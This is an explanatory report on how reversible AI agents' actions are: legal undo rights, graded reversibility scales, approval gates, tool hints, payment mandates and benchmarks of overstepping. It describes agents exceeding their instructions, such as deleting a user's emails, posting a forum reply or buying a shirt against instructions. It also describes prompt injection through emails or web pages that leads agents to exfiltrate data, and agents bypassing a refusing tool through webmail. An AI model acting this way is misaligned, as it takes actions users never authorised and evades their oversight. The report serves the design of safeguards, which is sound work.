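The table assumes that the agent acted through the user's own account and that nobody hacked it. The payment rows describe American law.

| Act | Who must agree | Deadline | Cost to the user | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resignation email | The employer, unless the notice never took effect | Usually none fixed, but delay weakens the case | None for asking; possibly the job | The employer's doubts about the employee |
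| 12-month plan accepted online, EU | Nobody | 14 days; longer if the seller didn't explain the right | Payment for service the user asked to start early | The provider's records |
| 12-month plan accepted online, US | The provider, unless its terms or state law allow cancellation | Set by those terms or that law | Often a fee for leaving early | Possibly a disputed bill |
| $500 by credit card | The card issuer, on a recognised ground | 60 days from the statement for a billing error | Up to $50 if unauthorised; otherwise possibly all of it | The shop may still claim payment |
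| $500 by debit card or instant payment | The user's bank, if unauthorised; otherwise the recipient | Two business days for the lowest limit after loss or theft; 60 days from the statement | $50 to $500 if unauthorised, more if late; otherwise possibly all of it | The recipient may keep the money |
| $500 by wire | The bank, once it has accepted the order; often the recipient too | Best before the bank sends it | Possibly all of it, plus fees | A debt that may be hard to collect |
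| $500 in cryptocurrency | The recipient | None | Possibly all of it | A permanent record of the transfer |
| Public post | The platform for the original; anyone else who holds a copy | None for deletion | None for deletion; possibly damages | Copies, and readers' memories |

The acts a person can legally take back can differ from those software can undo. An instant payment system could return $500 as quickly as it sent the money, but the recipient has a legal right to refuse. Conversely, if the provider of the European internet plan started the service without the customer's express request, the customer can withdraw after ten days and owe nothing, even though the service already used can't be returned.

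## How reversibility has been defined and graded

After an agent acts, courts and banks decide whether the user can undo the action. A harness has to determine whether each tool call is reversible before running it, so it needs a definition of "reversible" that a program can apply.

### Getting back to the earlier state

Researchers in automated planning, who write programs that work out sequences of actions, have long used such a definition. *Determining Action Reversibility in STRIPS Using Answer Set and Epistemic Logic Programming* (Faber, Morak and Chrpa, 2021) describes the world as a list of facts, each true or false. An action can be taken only when its preconditions hold, and it makes some facts true and others false. It is reversible if some sequence of available actions restores exactly the facts that held before it. If a[s] is the state that results from taking action a in state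 s, the sequence π reverses the action when π[a[s]] = s.

The "uniform" version of the definition requires a single sequence of actions to undo the original action in every state under consideration where that action is possible. Even starring an email can fail this requirement. Removing the star undoes the action, but if the email was already starred, removing the star leaves the mailbox different from before.

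Real actions can also have more than one outcome, and undoing them has a cost. *Cost-Sensitive Reversibility of Non-Deterministic Actions* (Canonaco, Pozanco and Borrajo, 2026) adds a budget to the definition. An action is weakly reversible within a budget if, whatever its outcome, there is a way back that costs no more than the budget. It is strongly reversible within the budget if a plan guarantees the return at that cost, even when every step has its worst outcome.

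Canonaco and colleagues give the example of a shopping agent whose steps each cost 1 unit, except that returning an item costs 10. Adding an item to the cart is strongly reversible for 1 unit, because the agent can remove the item or, if it sold out before reaching the cart, search for it again. Placing an order is harder to undo. Before the item ships, the agent can cancel, search for the item and put it back in the cart for 3 units. After it ships, the agent has to return it instead of cancelling, which raises the total to 12. Neither total is a guaranteed limit, because the item may sell out each time the agent tries to put it back. They suggest that agents could act alone when the guaranteed cost is small, and otherwise ask a person.

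The example also shows a weakness in the definition, which counts the order as reversed only when the item is back in the cart. A user who gets a full refund may not care whether the shop has sold out.

An older approach comes from DeepMind research on learning agents in small simulated worlds. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018) criticised the simple test of whether an agent can still return to its starting state in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*. That test penalises breaking one vase as heavily as breaking a hundred. It also rewards the agent for interfering with other people. In a simulated sushi restaurant, it led an agent to take a dish off the conveyor belt to stop a customer from eating it, because eating is irreversible. Relative reachability instead measures how much harder the agent's last action has made it to reach each possible state, compared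 with doing nothing, and averages the results.

Both methods suit a closed environment, where the designer can list every state and action. Someone else's inbox isn't such an environment, because the agent usually can't observe whether the manager has read a letter, and no tool can make her forget it. The result also depends on which facts the designer includes in the model. If the model covers only the user's own mailbox, sending a resignation counts as reversible, because deleting the copy in the "sent" folder restores the earlier state exactly.

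### What the agent can forget and what the world keeps

*Revisable by Design* (Zhai, Li and Wang, 2026) addresses users who change their minds while an agent is working. It separates the agent's epistemic state, meaning its context and the information it has gathered, from the world state, meaning what it has changed outside. A harness can always roll back the epistemic state by removing later turns of the conversation, but it can roll back only some changes to the world state. For example, removing a sent email from the agent's context does not unsend it, and the agent might then send it again.

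They sort actions into four classes by their effect on the world:

- Idempotent actions don't change it. Reading a file and fetching a web page are examples.
- Reversible actions have an exact inverse, so that doing both amounts to doing nothing. An agent can create a file and then delete it.
- Compensable actions have no exact inverse, but a further action leaves the world in a state that is acceptable under the user's new instructions. An agent can cancel a booked ticket for a fee.
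- Irreversible actions have no compensation, or only one that is prohibitively expensive. Examples are a settled payment and the deletion of data that exists nowhere else.

The first label, "idempotent", is slightly misleading. It usually means that doing something twice has the same effect as doing it once, and the paper's formula says the same. Deleting a file meets that definition, even though the file is gone afterward. The paper's definition in words, that the action leaves the world unchanged, is safer to use.

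The paper uses these classes to derive a limit on what any agent can do. If the user's new instructions conflict with a compensable action the agent has already taken, it has to compensate for that action, and if they conflict with an irreversible one, it can't fully satisfy them. This follows almost directly from the definitions, but in practice it means that a better model doesn't help after the agent has sent the email. A developer can help beforehand by adding a cancel function to a tool or leaving the irreversible step until last.

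Zhai and colleagues also rate each task by the share of its available tools that are idempotent or reversible. That figure is easy to calculate in advance, but it ignores how often the agent uses each tool. A task with nine tools for reading and one for sending email scores 0.9 whether the agent sends one message or fifty.

More debatably, they class a sent email as compensable because the agent can send a correction. A correction works for a wrong meeting time, but much less well for a resignation, which the employer may hold the user to, or for a message that gives away a secret.

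### Five classes, from no effect to irreversible

Waghmare and Sufi treat email more strictly. Their scale has five classes, each with a suggested default policy for the agent. The examples in the table illustrate the criteria.

| Class | Criterion | Default policy | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | Nothing outside changes | Act | Searching an inbox |
| R1, restorable | The user can restore the exact earlier state | Act, then notify | Editing a private file after saving a copy |
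| R2, compensable | A known further action reaches an acceptable equivalent at a bounded, knowable cost | Ask, or stay within a budget approved in advance | Buying something the shop will take back |
| R3, hard to recover | Recovery needs a person, an outside process or unbounded effort | Ask each time | Changing who has access to an account |
| R4, irreversible | Nobody can recall the effect or compensate for it | Never act alone | Publishing a post |

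A user can still authorise an R4 action explicitly. The policy only stops the agent from taking it on its own initiative.

Exact restoration is possible only if the earlier state was recorded in full, the user can write it back without anyone else's help, and no outsider has seen, received or acted on the changed state. A log that contains the old text of a web page meets the first requirement, but it isn't enough if the user has lost permission to edit the page or customers have already read the new version.

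Sending content to an outsider fails the third requirement because the sender can't take back what a reader has learned. Waghmare and Sufi therefore put every intended delivery to outsiders in R4, even on services that let the sender delete messages. A company running an agent can lower the class of other actions, but not disclosures, if it records a reason such as a confirmed backup.

Notifications that only accompany a change are graded less strictly. If moving a calendar entry alerts the guests, the class depends on whether the user can move the entry back. This keeps minor edits out of R4, but a guest who sees the alert may cancel a train ticket. Waghmare and Sufi acknowledge that the boundary needs clearer guidance.

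### Classifying the four examples

The same tool can belong in different classes depending on its arguments. Waghmare and Sufi classify each tool by its broadest effect, with rules that can lower the class for narrowly defined calls. If no rule matches, the higher class applies. A tool that the classifier doesn't recognise is normally R4.

Saving the resignation email as a draft is R1 if the employer can't see into the mailbox, because the user can delete the draft and nobody else has read it. Sending the email to the user's own address is also R1, since the user controls every copy. Sending it to the employer is R4.

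A rule for "send email" could therefore lower R4 to R1 when the email goes only to an address the user has confirmed as their own, with no one else copied in. A rule that only checked whether the recipient's address used the employer's domain would be unsafe, because the manager may also have a private address. Scheduling the letter for Friday would still be R4, even though the user could cancel it on Thursday, because a class describes what happens if the call succeeds as requested.

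For the 12-month contract, comparing plans is R0. Accepting one can't be R1, because the provider has received the acceptance and may act on it. The exact class depends on facts that don't appear in the tool call. A European consumer with 14 days to withdraw can cancel at a known cost, so the acceptance is R2. It is also R2 for an American user whose provider states an exit fee the user considers acceptable. If the provider has to agree to a cancellation, the acceptance is R3.

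The disclosure rule makes more sense if it applies only when the information itself is the problem, as with a leaked secret. A literal reading would put all these acceptances in R4, since each one delivers a message to an outsider, and hardly any purchase could then be R2.

Opening the checkout page for a $500 payment is R0. Once the agent pays, the grade depends on the recipient and the payment method. Paying a shop that promises refunds is R2, so an agent could do it alone within an approved budget. An instant transfer to a stranger is R3 at best, because the stranger has to agree to return the money. Sending cryptocurrency to an unknown wallet is R4.

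Typing a post without publishing it is R0, or R1 if the site saves drafts. Publishing it with the audience set to "only me" is R1, and making it public is R4. *WebGuard* (Zheng, Liao and colleagues, 2025) similarly rates typing a review as safe and posting it as high-risk on its own three-level scale.

A classifier can make these distinctions only if its input includes the recipient, the terms or the audience. For a click in a browser, it must also read the page or treat the click as irreversible.

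### How reliably anyone can assign the labels

Waghmare and Sufi classified 536 tools from 20 servers that use the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting agents to tools. A server is a program that offers tools for tasks such as handling files or payments. R0 contains 333 of the tools, R4 contains 115, and the three middle classes contain only 88 in total. The labels are drafts prepared with AI assistance, so they don't measure how often real actions are irreversible.

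Sufi then reviewed 150 of the tools and left two unrated for lack of evidence. Of his 148 ratings, 75 matched the draft, 67 were higher (more cautious), and six were lower.

Most of the agreement was at the ends of the scale. Of the 68 tools that the draft had put in R0 or R4, 58 kept their class, compared with 17 of the 80 in the middle three classes. The scale was least stable at the boundary between acting and asking first. Only one of the 31 tools in R1 stayed there, and the other 30 moved up to classes in which an agent should normally ask.

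The sample included every R1 and R2 tool, so it exaggerates the disagreement across the registry. Weighting each class by its actual size would raise the match rate to about 74%. But even that rate wouldn't measure agreement between two people, because an AI system proposed 139 of the ratings and Sufi, a coauthor, approved them in batches. Some proposals were wrong. For example, the system rated a browser search tool as having no effect, although the tool has an option to write the results to a file.

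Many of the differences came from unstated assumptions. A reviewer who assumes somebody may have seen a change will rate it higher than one who assumes nobody has. Reviewers can also differ on who is available to perform the recovery and whether to count the chance that it fails.

The protocol has its own labels, which developers can attach to a tool as hints. They indicate whether the tool only reads, whether its changes are destructive, whether repeating a call is safe, and whether the tool reaches beyond a closed system. Waghmare and Sufi mapped these hints to their classes. Read-only tools became R0, and any other tools that reach beyond a closed system became R4. Of the remaining tools, destructive ones became R3 and the rest became R1.

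Of the 481 tools that could be compared, 118 received a different class from the hints than from the registry. The hints gave a higher class in 85 cases and a lower one in 33. Part of the mismatch comes from the translation, which never produces R2 because the hints don't mention refunds or other compensation. Another part comes from the hint about reaching outside, which covers much more than disclosure and helped put 32 of the 39 R3 tools in R4. The protocol's maintainers also chose cautious defaults. According to the Model Context Protocol (2026) blog, software should assume that a tool without hints is destructive and reaches outside.

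A class that is too high means an unnecessary question for the user, while one that is too low can let a harmful call through. Ten tools that the registry puts in R4 would be R0 based on their hints. Either the hints or the registry could be wrong, and only testing each tool would show which. Hints also describe a tool rather than a call, so they are the same for a letter to oneself and a letter to one's employer.

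People disagree about reversibility outside this registry too. In *From Interaction to Impact*, Zhang, Schoop and colleagues (2024) asked trained annotators to label actions in phone apps. The first two annotators chose the same reversibility label 55.5% of the time, but agreed on the overall level of impact 95% of the time. Impact was easy to judge because most of the actions were harmless browsing. Some of the reversibility labels were similar, such as those for actions that can be undone in one step and those that take several.

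The language models that Zheng and colleagues tested in 2025 also had trouble, assigning the right risk level to website actions less than 60% of the time. A small model trained on the study's data reached 80%. Newer models may well do better, but a model can't learn a consistent boundary from people who disagree about where it is.

### What a reversibility scale leaves out

Even if the scale were perfectly reliable, an action's grade would indicate little about how much the action matters. Texting a friend "running five minutes late" is R4, so under the default policy an agent could never do it alone, while buying a $5,000 sofa with a right to return it is R2. The unapproved email from Katie Jacobs Stanton's account, which she called innocuous, was also R4. Waghmare and Sufi leave severity to a separate judgement, although the approved budget in their R2 policy partly accounts for it in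 purchases. Their scheme has no comparable way to separate trivial messages from serious ones.

Grading reversibility more finely still doesn't show how much is at stake. *POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) scores each call from 0 to 1. An exact undo's score is the confidence assigned by whoever wrote the rule for it. A compensating action scores lower for anything it fails to restore, such as a cancellation fee, and an external side effect scores 0. A sequence takes the score of its weakest step, and the system refuses anything below 0.8. A score of 0.7 could therefore mean a certain but incomplete refund, or a complete undo that the rule's author wasn't sure about, and in either case the amount at stake could be $5 or $5,000. Kang and colleagues note that the score doesn't measure overall safety or whether the user authorised the action.

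A reversibility scale can permit an agent to exceed its instructions. *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a user, Emily, who asks her agent only for suggestions, but the agent archives several email threads and deletes a few promotional emails. If the deleted messages are still in the trash, these actions are R1, so under the default policy the agent should go ahead and notify her afterwards.

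Some taxonomies give more weight to effects on other people. *WebGuard* counts an action as high-risk if its consequences are significant or irreversible and may affect others or carry legal, financial or ethical risks. Its examples include booking a test drive. A phone call would cancel the booking, but it may be listed because a dealer sets aside a car and an hour of staff time.

*From Interaction to Impact*, by researchers from Apple and the University of Washington, draws on workshops with 12 experts to define ten categories of impact, one of which is reversibility. Another covers effects on other users, including "social perception changes", such as when a post with strong opinions changes what people think of the user. A separate category records what remains after an undo, such as an edit history or a confirmation email. The reversibility category allows for deadlines and stages, since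 a message may be retractable for two minutes and an order is easier to cancel before it ships. The researchers suggest that users could base their own policies on these categories, for instance by treating anything that changes how others see them as significant.

That would cover the public post and probably the resignation. It might miss the internet plan, which would count in the taxonomy as a transaction that changes the user's assets. None of these scales has a category for actions that other people can hold the user to. On the five-class scale, resigning is in R4 along with deleting a private file, and signing up for the plan with a withdrawal right is in R2 along with creating a database table.

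A commitment can also become harder to reverse after the agent makes it. The European plan may no longer be R2 once the withdrawal period ends, and an American user may ratify a contract by knowingly keeping the service. A label attached to the tool call records neither change, so the harness would have to track the deadline separately.

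## How agent software and payment protocols hold actions for approval

A harness can still send an email labelled as irreversible unless a check stops it. Developers can put that check in the model, the harness, or the tool, or with an outside party such as a shop or a bank. Its location determines which mistakes it will catch.

### Where the gate can sit

One option is to train the model to ask for approval. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) describes an agent trained to request confirmation before steps such as completing a purchase or sending an email. A model can consider what a message means, so it may ask before sending a resignation but not before sending lunch plans, even though both go through the same tool. But training doesn't guarantee that the model will ask. In OpenAI's tests, the agent asked in 91% of the cases where it should have, which the company considered an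 underestimate, and in nearly all cases involving payments or high-stakes messages. Instructions hidden in a web page can also override the training. OpenAI added a "watch mode" that paused the agent on sensitive sites, such as webmail or a bank, when the user stopped watching. The company has since withdrawn this agent in favour of ChatGPT Work, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent* help page.

An approval gate in the harness works even when the model doesn't generate a request for approval. *Azure Human Approvals* (Bertram, 2026), a guide to building a gate with Microsoft's agent service, explains that a real gate stops the run before the tool call executes and resumes it only after an identified person has decided. The guide contrasts this with two things that teams mistake for a gate: an approval card in a chat channel when no process is waiting for the response, and a true-or-false "approved"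 field that the calling software fills in itself.

The harness can inspect a call but cannot always determine its consequences, for example when the call is a browser click or a request to run a named script. It also controls only its own calls, so it cannot block actions by a second agent that the user has connected to the same mailbox.

The tool often has better information about what an action will do. A database tool can recognise that a query will delete records, and a hosting tool can calculate what a new project will cost. The Model Context Protocol gives tools a standard way to pause during a call and ask the user to confirm, and a July 2026 revision made this easier for services that don't keep a connection open to each user. Supabase, a database company, plans to use the revised method to confirm deletions and the cost of new projects, according to Model Context Protocol (2026).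 But the tool sends its question to the harness and cannot directly check who answers, so a badly built harness could let the model answer in the user's place. The agent might also bypass the tool, for example by opening webmail in a browser after the mail tool has refused.

IETF's *EP Authorization Receipts* (2026) proposes giving the tool better proof of approval through a record, made before execution, that a named person approved one exact action. It is an individual's early draft, and most such drafts never become internet standards.

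Finally, the party receiving the payment or instruction can require approval directly from the user. Some ChatGPT plugins can carry out financial transactions such as trades. OpenAI's *Connected apps in ChatGPT* requires the user to confirm each transaction separately in a process that the financial provider controls, even if the user has saved a permission for the app. Stripe's Link wallet similarly requires approval of every spending request before it gives the agent a payment credential, according to notes on sysdesign-wiki. Because the approval doesn't pass through the agent's software, a fault in that software can't produce a false approval.

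This kind of gate protects the $500 payment much better than the resignation. A payment provider has a reason to check that the user approved the payment, since it may have to handle the complaint afterwards, while an employer's mail server delivers a resignation email without checking for approval.

### One email, from proposal to log entry

Suppose the user asks for a draft resignation letter, and the model instead requests "send email" with the manager's address, a subject and the full text. The harness has received the request, but no email has gone out yet.

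The harness looks up the rule for this call. OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT* lists settings for connected apps that range from "always ask" to "allow all actions". A setting for one connected account applies only to that account, and an employer's workspace policy can override the user's choice. A more careful harness could also check the call's arguments and, for example, let the agent email the user's own address without asking. Here the recipient is someone else, and the rule is to ask.

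The harness then saves the state of the run and suspends it. It has to suspend the run fully, because the user may be asleep. The suspension also needs a time limit, after which the harness should treat silence as a refusal.

Next it shows the user what the agent wants to do, and this has to include the action's arguments, such as the recipient's address. In the resignation example, the address alone would reveal the mistake. A card reading only "ChatGPT wants to use your email" would be nearly useless, since the user did ask for help with an email. When ChatGPT sends texts through Apple Messages, the user by default approves both the message and the recipients, according to OpenAI (2026).

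The user can refuse the call or allow it once. Some cards also have an "always allow" button, which changes the rule for later calls, whose contents the user hasn't seen. OpenAI doesn't offer that button for actions that need additional safety review, or to members of employer-managed workspaces.

If the user approves, the harness runs the call it was holding and returns the result to the model. If the user refuses, the model receives the refusal as the result.

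The last step is to log each decision, which Bertram's guide has developers do because Microsoft's platform leaves it to them. To settle a later dispute, the entry needs the action's full arguments as well as the time and the approver's name. An entry that reads "email sent, user approved" doesn't show which version of the email the user saw.

### Approving one exact act, once

Approval has to cover the exact arguments of a call, because the agent can produce a different call after the pause. If the user approved only the general act of sending an email, the model could add a recipient or rewrite a paragraph before sending it. Any change to the arguments should cancel the approval and require a new one.

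*Non-blocking human-in-the-loop agents* (Caldeira, 2026) demonstrates how a tool can require approval before it acts. In the paper's example, an agent calls a database tool to run a script that deletes an old table of users. The tool returns a form instead of running the script. A person uses the form to confirm the deletion and say whether the database is for development, staging or production. The tool also returns a token, a cryptographically signed piece of data that contains the names of the database cluster and the script, along with the time.

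The server then closes the connection. In many earlier systems, it had to stay open while the person read the form, and a routine restart could destroy the paused call. Now the harness collects the answer and resends the original call with the answer and token attached. The server checks that the signature is valid, the token is less than five minutes old, and the cluster and script are the same as before. If any check fails, the script doesn't run.

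The token in the demonstration contains the script's name but not its text, so someone who edited the file during those five minutes could get a different script past the check. Adding a fingerprint of the file's contents to the token would fix this. An email tool should likewise tie the approval to the email's text instead of the draft's ID number.

Caldeira also recommends including the authenticated user in the signed data, so that one person can't use another's approval, and limiting how often a tool may send a question. Without that limit, a faulty tool could send the same question forever.

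Another problem is that the harness resumes the call by sending it again, which may repeat the call's effect. TinyFish's *The protocol learned to stop and ask* quotes May 2026 guidance from the US National Security Agency, which warned that idempotency "is not directly enforced by MCP".

Suppose the user approves a $500 payment and the tool makes it, but the connection fails before the result reaches the harness, so the harness has no record of whether the payment went through. If it sends the call again within five minutes, the token is still valid, and the merchant may receive $1,000. The usual solution is to give each approved action a unique number. The tool stores the numbers it has used and answers a repeated request with the original result. Without this feature, the harness should check the account for the payment before trying again.

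### What a tool's hints can tell the harness

The harness has to classify a tool before it can look up a rule. It can start with the Model Context Protocol's four true-or-false hints.

| Hint | What "true" means | Default |
|---|---|---|
| Read-only | The tool changes nothing | False |
| Destructive | Its changes may destroy something, not just add to it | True |
| Idempotent | Repeating a call with the same arguments is safe | False |
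| Open-world | It deals with outside people or systems | True |

The hints default to the cautious values. Software can use them to skip the approval request for a read-only tool or show a warning before a destructive one runs. *MCP Tool Annotations as Risk Vocabulary* (Vaughan, 2026) describes how the command-line version of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, uses the hints in its approval rules.

Developers write the hints for their own servers, so a malicious server can label a tool read-only and have it delete files. Model Context Protocol's reference page, *Class ToolAnnotations*, says software should never base decisions about using a tool on hints from an untrusted server. Justin Spahr-Summers, one of the protocol's inventors, asked during the original review how software could use a flag it couldn't trust. The maintainers let each developer decide how much weight to give the hints. Most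 software trusts any server the user has installed, according to Model Context Protocol.

A harness can miss a binding act even when developers set a tool's hints honestly. The maintainers advise developers to mark a tool as non-destructive if it only adds things. Sending an email only adds a message, so a conscientious developer could mark "send email" as non-destructive. A harness that required approval only for destructive tools would then send a resignation email without checking with the user. Requiring approval for any tool that is open-world and not read-only would work better, although the user would also have to approve every trivial message.

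The hints also describe each tool separately, but some risks come from combining tools. Searching a mailbox is fairly safe on its own. It becomes dangerous if the agent can also post messages elsewhere, because an attacker can email the user instructions for the agent to find private data and pass it on. Several proposals would add hints to help a harness detect that an agent has read untrusted content and require approval for more of its actions from then on.

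### What current products ask about

OpenAI has different approval rules for ChatGPT's cloud browser and for connected apps. OpenAI says that in the cloud browser, permission to visit a website is separate from approval of what the agent does there, so a user who allows a utility company's site hasn't allowed the agent to accept a plan on it. For connected apps, OpenAI treats an action as riskier if it affects another service, exposes sensitive information or is hard to undo. Its examples include emails, comments, invitations and purchases. If a user selects "allow low-risk actions", ChatGPT may still ask before taking these riskier actions, or may refuse them without asking. "Allow all actions" is available for some individual apps but not as a default for the whole account.

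Claude in Chrome is stricter about purchases, which Anthropic's permissions guide forbids. Other actions go through an automated check, so the user is interrupted less often but doesn't see an action's arguments before it runs.

OpenAI trained its 2025 agent to refuse high-stakes tasks such as transfers between financial accounts. Its current plugins can handle certain transactions, but much of the protection now comes from the provider's confirmation process. OpenAI tells users to check the provider's receipt, because a message from ChatGPT doesn't prove that a transaction went through.

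Amazon's cloud business, AWS, has less consistent rules for its FinOps Agent, a preview product that helps companies manage cloud spending. The agent can do three things outside its own system: create an issue in the project tracker Jira, comment on one, and post to the workplace chat service Slack. According to AWS's *Agent guardrail controls*, Slack posts never need approval, but the two Jira actions do if a person starts them in a chat or as an on-demand task. Jira actions that are part of a scheduled or event-based automation don't need approval, because the user authorised them when setting it up.

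The advance authorisation covers a type of action before its contents exist. AWS warns that the agent may misidentify the cause of a rise in spending, and an automated Jira comment could present that mistake to colleagues before anyone has checked it. OpenAI's tasks that start on an event, such as the arrival of a new email, instead wait for the user if an action needs approval.

It is also hard to see why a Slack post should need less approval than a Jira comment. The user has specified the channel but hasn't read the message, and colleagues may read it within seconds.

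| Product | Act | When the user approves |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT cloud browser | Payments, bookings and other commitments | Before each one |
| ChatGPT connected apps | Emails, comments, purchases | Depends on the setting and the risk |
| ChatGPT with Apple Messages | Texts | Before sending, by default |
| ChatGPT financial plugins | Trades and similar transactions | Before each one, with the provider |
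| Stripe's Link wallet | Purchases | Before each one, in the wallet |
| AWS FinOps Agent | Jira issues and comments | In chats and on-demand tasks, not in automations |
| AWS FinOps Agent | Slack posts | Never |

### Buying a chair with a signed mandate

Some payment protocols have the shop demand proof of the user's consent. In Google's Agent Payments Protocol, or AP2, the proof is a mandate, a signed, machine-readable record of what the user has authorised an agent to buy. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* treats the shopping agent as a potential attacker, so it requires ordinary, predictable code to perform every check, even if a language model handles the rest of the conversation.

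Suppose a user wants an office chair and the agent finds one for $460. The shop draws up the order and signs it electronically. The agent passes the order to a screen that no language model may control, which AP2 calls a trusted surface. The user sees the chair and the price there, then signs a checkout mandate for the purchase and a payment mandate for paying for it. Both mandates include a hash of the shop's order, a short code that changes if anything in the order changes.

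The agent sends the payment mandate to the credential provider, the company that supplies the means of payment. The provider checks the mandate and releases a payment credential, which the agent gives to the shop along with the checkout mandate. The shop compares the hash the user signed with the hash of its own order. If the agent had switched to a $490 chair after the user approved, the hashes would differ and the shop would have to reject the order. If the hashes match, the payment processor takes the money, and the agent receives separate receipts for the order and the payment.

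The user can also authorise a purchase in advance by signing "open" mandates, which contain limits instead of a finished order. These can limit merchants and items, according to Eco's explainer on AP2. For example, the user might authorise the purchase of one office chair, from either of two shops, for at most $500. The open mandates include the agent's public key, so another agent can't use them. AP2 recommends the shortest expiry date that leaves time for the task. When the agent finds a chair, it signs the final mandates itself. The shop then checks the order against the user's limits, and the credential provider checks the payment.

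These checks don't test whether the user would have liked the chair. If the agent spends $499 on an ugly one, every check passes, and the mandates become good evidence that the user authorised the purchase.

AP2 has a rule to prevent an agent from making a purchase twice with one authorisation. After using an open mandate, the agent may not present another until it receives a rejection of the first attempt. But this rule relies on the agent to behave well, which AP2 otherwise doesn't assume. It would be safer for the credential provider to keep its own list of the mandates it has already honoured.

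### What the mandates prove in a dispute

In a dispute, someone can check that the two mandates and two receipts match. If the user denies approving the $460 chair, the signature is strong evidence against them. If the user's limit was $500 and the payment was $560, the records show that somebody should have refused it.

The records are weaker evidence of what the user originally asked for. The agent writes the mandates based on its own interpretation of the request, and AP2 doesn't specify how it does this. If the user asked to rent a chair by the month and the agent drew up a purchase, the mandates would show only the purchase. The user could catch that mistake on the trusted surface before signing.

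AP2 also allows a shop to rely on a list of trusted agent providers instead of the user's own credential. In a dispute, the proof of consent then comes partly from a company whose agent may have caused the problem. The protocol doesn't specify how long anyone must keep the records, how to retrieve them or how to resolve disputes.

Luitel (2026), in *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money*, criticises such records with an example. A user tells an agent to find a shirt under $30 but not to buy it, and the agent buys it. The shop has an order from the user's account, the agent's developer has the instruction, and the payment service has the charge. All three records may be accurate, but nothing in them connects the charge to the instruction. The shop saw a valid access token, which the user may have granted weeks earlier for another purpose.

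The article's headline, which calls Google's protocol "no help" with unapproved purchases, is harsher than Luitel's argument and partly wrong. Under AP2's rules, a shop must receive a valid mandate before completing an order. The shirt buyer signed none, so the shop should refuse the order. But this only works if the shop uses AP2, and an agent that pays with a saved card on an ordinary checkout page bypasses the protocol. Luitel is also right that AP2 doesn't decide who bears the loss.

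Luitel proposes that the user approve a structured version of each task, such as "search for 15 minutes, no purchase". The developer would sign it, and the agent would include a reference to it in every request. The shop would check the approved task before charging the card. This would stop the shirt purchase and record why, but only if the developer, the shop and the payment service all took part.

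It isn't clear how soon that will happen. Clifford Chance's *Roundtable on agentic payments and the emerging regulatory landscape* (2026) counts four major standards for agent payments, including AP2, that appeared within a year. Another, x402, had reportedly handled more than 150 million transactions, but its volumes had since fallen considerably. According to AP2, work on making it a formal standard continues at FIDO, the industry alliance behind passkeys.

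### Recording the terms an agent accepts

A mandate shows what the user agreed to buy but not necessarily the legal terms of the purchase. The Legal Context Protocol, which launched in June 2026, is meant to preserve those terms. Its stewards are the American Arbitration Association, which administers private dispute resolution, and the company Integra Ledger.

Under Legal Context Protocol's *The Standard*, a seller publishes a small file whose only required field is a link to the seller's terms. If the seller also includes a hash of the terms, the agent checks the terms against it before paying and records the hash with the payment, and each side keeps a copy of the terms. If an internet provider later demands a $200 exit fee, the user can prove whether the terms the agent accepted included one. The record doesn't make the contract enforceable or show that the user wanted it.

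Sources disagree on whether the Legal Context Protocol holds purchases for approval. PYMNTS's *Legal Context Protocol Logs the Terms AI Agents Accept* (2026) reported in September that it halts high-value or unfamiliar purchases until a person signs off. The American Arbitration Association's *Introducing the Legal Context Protocol* describes it as an audit trail that is outside the payment path and doesn't block deals.

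The draft Legal Context Protocol includes an advisory *Buyer Policy*, which suggests that buyers set their own limits and have their software stop before signing when a deal exceeds them. The suggested triggers include a first purchase from a seller and any commitment above a set amount. Because the policy is advisory, there is an approval step only if the buyer's side builds one, and the approval can come from a "supervisor agent" instead of a person.

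The limits also have to suit the buyer. A sample policy from the Legal Context Protocol requires human approval above $10,000, which may be sensible for a business. But the $60-a-month internet plan commits the user to only $720, so under that policy the agent could sign it without asking. A policy can also cap contract length, which would be more useful for most consumers.

The buyer's software checks specific fields, such as price and governing law, and not the wording of the terms. This prevents a seller from influencing the decision with instructions hidden in the document. However, the check will miss an automatic renewal that the seller mentions only in the text.

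### Official guidance

Singapore's voluntary *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, published in January 2026, recommends that organisations define when a person must approve an agent's work. Its examples include irreversible actions.

American efforts have concentrated more on proving an agent's authority. In February 2026, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a draft concept paper on how an agent can do this and link its authority to a person. Luitel points out that the first stage covers agents working inside organisations. NIST may later address agents used by individuals, but for now its work does not cover someone whose personal AI assistant accepts a contract with an outside company.

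Senator Mark Warner's AI AGENT Act, introduced in July 2026, covers agents acting for individual users. It would generally require them to keep real-time records of their actions, and would direct NIST to identify or develop standards for verifying that a user had delegated authority. It wouldn't expressly require companies to link their records, so the shirt buyer could still get no answer from three accurate files.

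Guidance and product pages cannot establish how well an approval gate works. OpenAI writes that ChatGPT "is designed to request confirmation" before consequential actions in the cloud browser, and in the next sentence that it will ask, but only tests can show how often it does.

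## How often agents exceed their instructions in tests

Researchers can measure overstepping by giving agents tasks in simulated accounts. They write the instruction and log every tool call, so they have the evidence that most incident reports lack. The rates they find depend heavily on which tasks they choose.

### An instruction and a list of forbidden acts

Zhang and colleagues built a set of tests called AuthorizationBench. Each test has an "authorization contract" containing the user's instruction, the criteria for completing the task, and a list of actions outside the instruction. A run counts as complete if the agent meets at least one criterion, and as out of authorization if it takes at least one listed action.

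In the earlier forum case, the instruction covered diagnosing the error and consulting the forum, but not posting. The agent posted a reply and then reported the correct fix, so a test that checked only the fix would have counted the run as a success. Zhang and colleagues scored it as complete but out of authorization, and would have done so even if the reply had been harmless.

The agent never sees the list of forbidden acts, and nothing in the simulation blocks them. Each task can be finished without a forbidden act. A second language model plays the user, answers only when the agent contacts it, and refuses any forbidden act the agent proposes.

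The team started from 44 real cases and varied their setting, stakes and circumstances to produce 286 tasks in ten areas of life and work. Each task puts some pressure on the agent. Most pressures are ordinary, such as a vague request, an inbox too long for the model to take in at once, or a proper procedure that takes more steps than a shortcut. Others are malicious, such as a forged approval.

Zhang and colleagues tested four models in a total of 6,864 runs: Claude Sonnet 5, GLM 5.3, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash. They ran each model in three harnesses and at two levels of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much a model works through a problem before it acts.

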